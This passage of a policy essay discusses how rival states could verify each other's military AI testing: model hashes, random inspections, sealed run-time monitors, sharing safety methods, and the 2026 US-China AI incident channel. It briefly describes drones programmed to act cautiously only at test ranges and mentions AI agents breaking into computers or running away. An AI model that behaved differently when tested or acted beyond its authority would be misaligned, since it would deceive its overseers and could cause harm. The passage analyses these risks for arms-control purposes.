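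American, Chinese and Russian standards bodies already take part in SC 42, the international subcommittee on civil AI standards. Under the 22 practices, governments should also draw on ISO, IEC and IEEE. The most realistic common standard for rivals may therefore be a civil test method that each army adopts separately, with its own secret thresholds. States could do this without signing a military agreement, but they would not know whether each other's thresholds were any good.

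### Why a model is harder to inspect than a missile

Rival states have checked each other's compliance with arms-control treaties before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-20 missiles, but allowed it to keep the SS-25, which looked similar inside its launch canister. Because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the canister, without opening it or learning how the warheads worked.

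A drone gives off no comparable signal to show which model it is running, and two physically identical drones can carry different software. A missile takes a factory months to build and is hard to hide, while an operator can copy a detector onto a thousand drones or replace it by radio after the inspectors leave. The missile treaty banned objects that inspectors could look for, whereas a test standard requires work that should have happened earlier, and examining the detector may not show whether it did because the tested and untested versions may be the same file.

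Cryptography offers a partial remedy. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one number in a model changes the code. A state could give its rival the hash of each version it has tested. An inspector would later choose a drone at random, watch a computer calculate the hash of the model on board, and check it against the hashes the state had provided, without learning anything about the model's weights.

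Suppose 20 of a state's 200 drones carry an untested version, and inspectors check 15 drones at random. They have about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 20. But if the state gets a day's notice and can reload every drone in an hour, it can install the tested version before the inspectors arrive, and they will find none. A matching hash also doesn't show that the tests were adequate, or that the drone will run the file the inspector checked instead of another one hidden in its memory.

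A protected chip could record which software a drone loads and sign the record, which would make it harder to swap models between inspections. But Chinese inspectors wouldn't trust an American chip, and the Pentagon wouldn't put a Chinese one in its drones. Nuclear scientists have faced the same problem. British and Norwegian researchers jointly built a detector for checking warheads that shows only a green or red light, so inspectors never see the secret measurements. Both sides still have to be convinced that such a device has no hidden functions, and an AI chip is far more complex than a radiation detector.

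Inspectors could instead watch the tests. This could take months, and the inspectors would learn how well the weapon performs. A state could also deceive them by programming a drone to behave more cautiously whenever it was at a test range. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they lasted. Letting the inspectors choose the location and scenarios would make deception harder, but few armies would agree to it.

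Redundancy could make inspection easier. If a drone's run-time monitor is a separate box with a few hundred lines of code, foreign inspectors can check that it stops the drone at a border without seeing the neural network that steers it, which would be much harder to inspect. Engineers could fit a physical seal that shows whether anyone has opened the box. This approach works only for limits simple enough for a monitor to enforce, and a state could still disconnect the box in a war.

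These remedies make cheating harder but can't rule it out, so they work better for rivals that mainly want reassurance than for rivals that would gain a lot by cheating.

### Sharing nuclear safety technology

The US AI commission dates the sharing of permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, to the 1970s. But John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, publicly described the idea in December 1962 and hoped Moscow would copy it. Each country was safer if the other's officers couldn't launch a weapon without orders.

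Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied when such sharing works in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He compared American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan, and concluded that much depends on how complex the technology is. A country can pass on a simple idea in a speech. More complex technology depends on practical knowledge that is hard to write down, so experts from both countries have to work together. They need enough trust to do this without revealing how their weapons work.

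American and Russian weapons scientists built such trust by working together from the late 1980s, and in the 1990s they exchanged more advanced methods for protecting warheads. In the same decade, the United States declined to share its locks with China. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had begun exchanges, but these ended amid accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but withheld its most advanced locks, while Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden off switch.

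Four cases are too few to show how much the scientists' trust mattered. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on better terms with Washington, which would have made any cooperation easier. But the distinction between simple and complex technology is useful for AI. A state can publish the arithmetic of trials or the design of a run-time monitor, and a rival can write its own version without worrying about hidden code. Searching for inputs that deceive a neural network takes experience, and American testers would be reluctant to use real weapons to teach Chinese testers how to do it.

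A small group of American and Chinese experts on AI testing met over nearly two years to produce the 22 practices, so they have already begun to build some of this trust. But the group is unofficial, and a spying scandal could quickly end its work, as one ended the exchanges with China on nuclear issues.

### Whether shared tests strengthen an enemy

Most AI tests, unlike locks on nuclear weapons, can also make a rival's weapons more effective. Whether they are still worth sharing depends largely on how likely an accidental war is.

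Suppose there is a 2% chance of an accidental war between two rivals in a given year and a 1% chance of a deliberate one. If one of them shares test methods that halve the risk of accidental war, the total risk falls from about 3% to 2%. Sharing is then worthwhile unless the rival's better weapons would increase the harm from any war by more than 50%. But if the initial chance of accidental war is only 0.1%, the total risk falls from 1.1% to 1.05%, and a 5% increase in the harm from war is enough to cancel the benefit.

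These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation also assumes that better weapons don't make a rival more willing to start a war. It still helps explain why reasonable people disagree about sharing. People who think accidents are a large part of the danger will favour sharing methods that those more worried about a deliberate attack would keep secret.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states share only general information about how they organise their testing, to reduce the danger of improving a rival's weapons. But information too general to improve a rival's weapons probably wouldn't make them much safer either. It could still reassure the rival that the state is running tests.

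It makes more sense to sort the material by what it reveals:

| Material | What a rival could gain from it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas for the number of trials | Almost nothing, since textbooks contain them | Publish |
| Designs for monitors that enforce borders or return a craft to base | Safer craft, with little gain in accuracy | Publish or exchange |
| Rules for investigating accidents | Fewer repeated accidents, and some gain in reliability | Exchange |
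| Pass marks for a particular weapon | A rough idea of how well the weapon performs | Share with allies only |
| Test images and successful attacks | A guide to deceiving the weapon | Keep secret |

An enemy can use a published pass mark to evade a system. If an army states that its detector must find 90% of vehicles at up to 2,000 metres, an enemy knows to keep its vehicles farther away. Publishing only the measurement method avoids this, but a foreign government then can't tell whether the pass mark is 90% or 50%.

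### The US-China channel since September 2026

American and Chinese officials have recently begun to discuss AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for them to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls, the most contentious part of the two countries' dealings over AI.

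Five days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement on "SI incidents", for super intelligence, and the Chinese one on "AI incidents". The American term is President Trump's name for AI in general, so the difference may not matter unless one side later argues that a simple target detector isn't super intelligence and its failures don't need reporting.

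InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement didn't specify which incidents justify using the channel, what each side would disclose or when it would start working. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested which incidents might qualify. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

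On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be an official exchange of methods, but he was referring to advanced models in general and didn't mention how either army tests its weapons. Neither government appears to have published any methods exchanged since.

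Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi called for the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi had used similar words at the White House in September, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), so China may not see the Shenzhen understanding as a new commitment.

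If both governments accept Bessent's version, it will go further than their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, because it also covers major conventional operations. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough. Until they do, an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute could count as involved. A technical standard could set a minimum time per target and require a log of each approval, but nobody has announced any work on one.

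So far, the two governments have agreed to talk about incidents and perhaps to exchange test methods, but they haven't adopted a common standard or allowed any inspections. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel quoted by VOA that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

Triolo points out that even a simple alert would require both governments first to make major AI companies report serious incidents, and then to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would give American vendors 72 hours to report an acute incident. If officials then took another day to decide whether to use the channel, Beijing could hear of a runaway agent four days after the company discovered it. That would help with a later investigation, but in a crisis Chinese commanders would probably have decided by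 then whether they were under attack. An alert about military AI would therefore need a much shorter limit, perhaps an hour, and would have to come from the armed forces.
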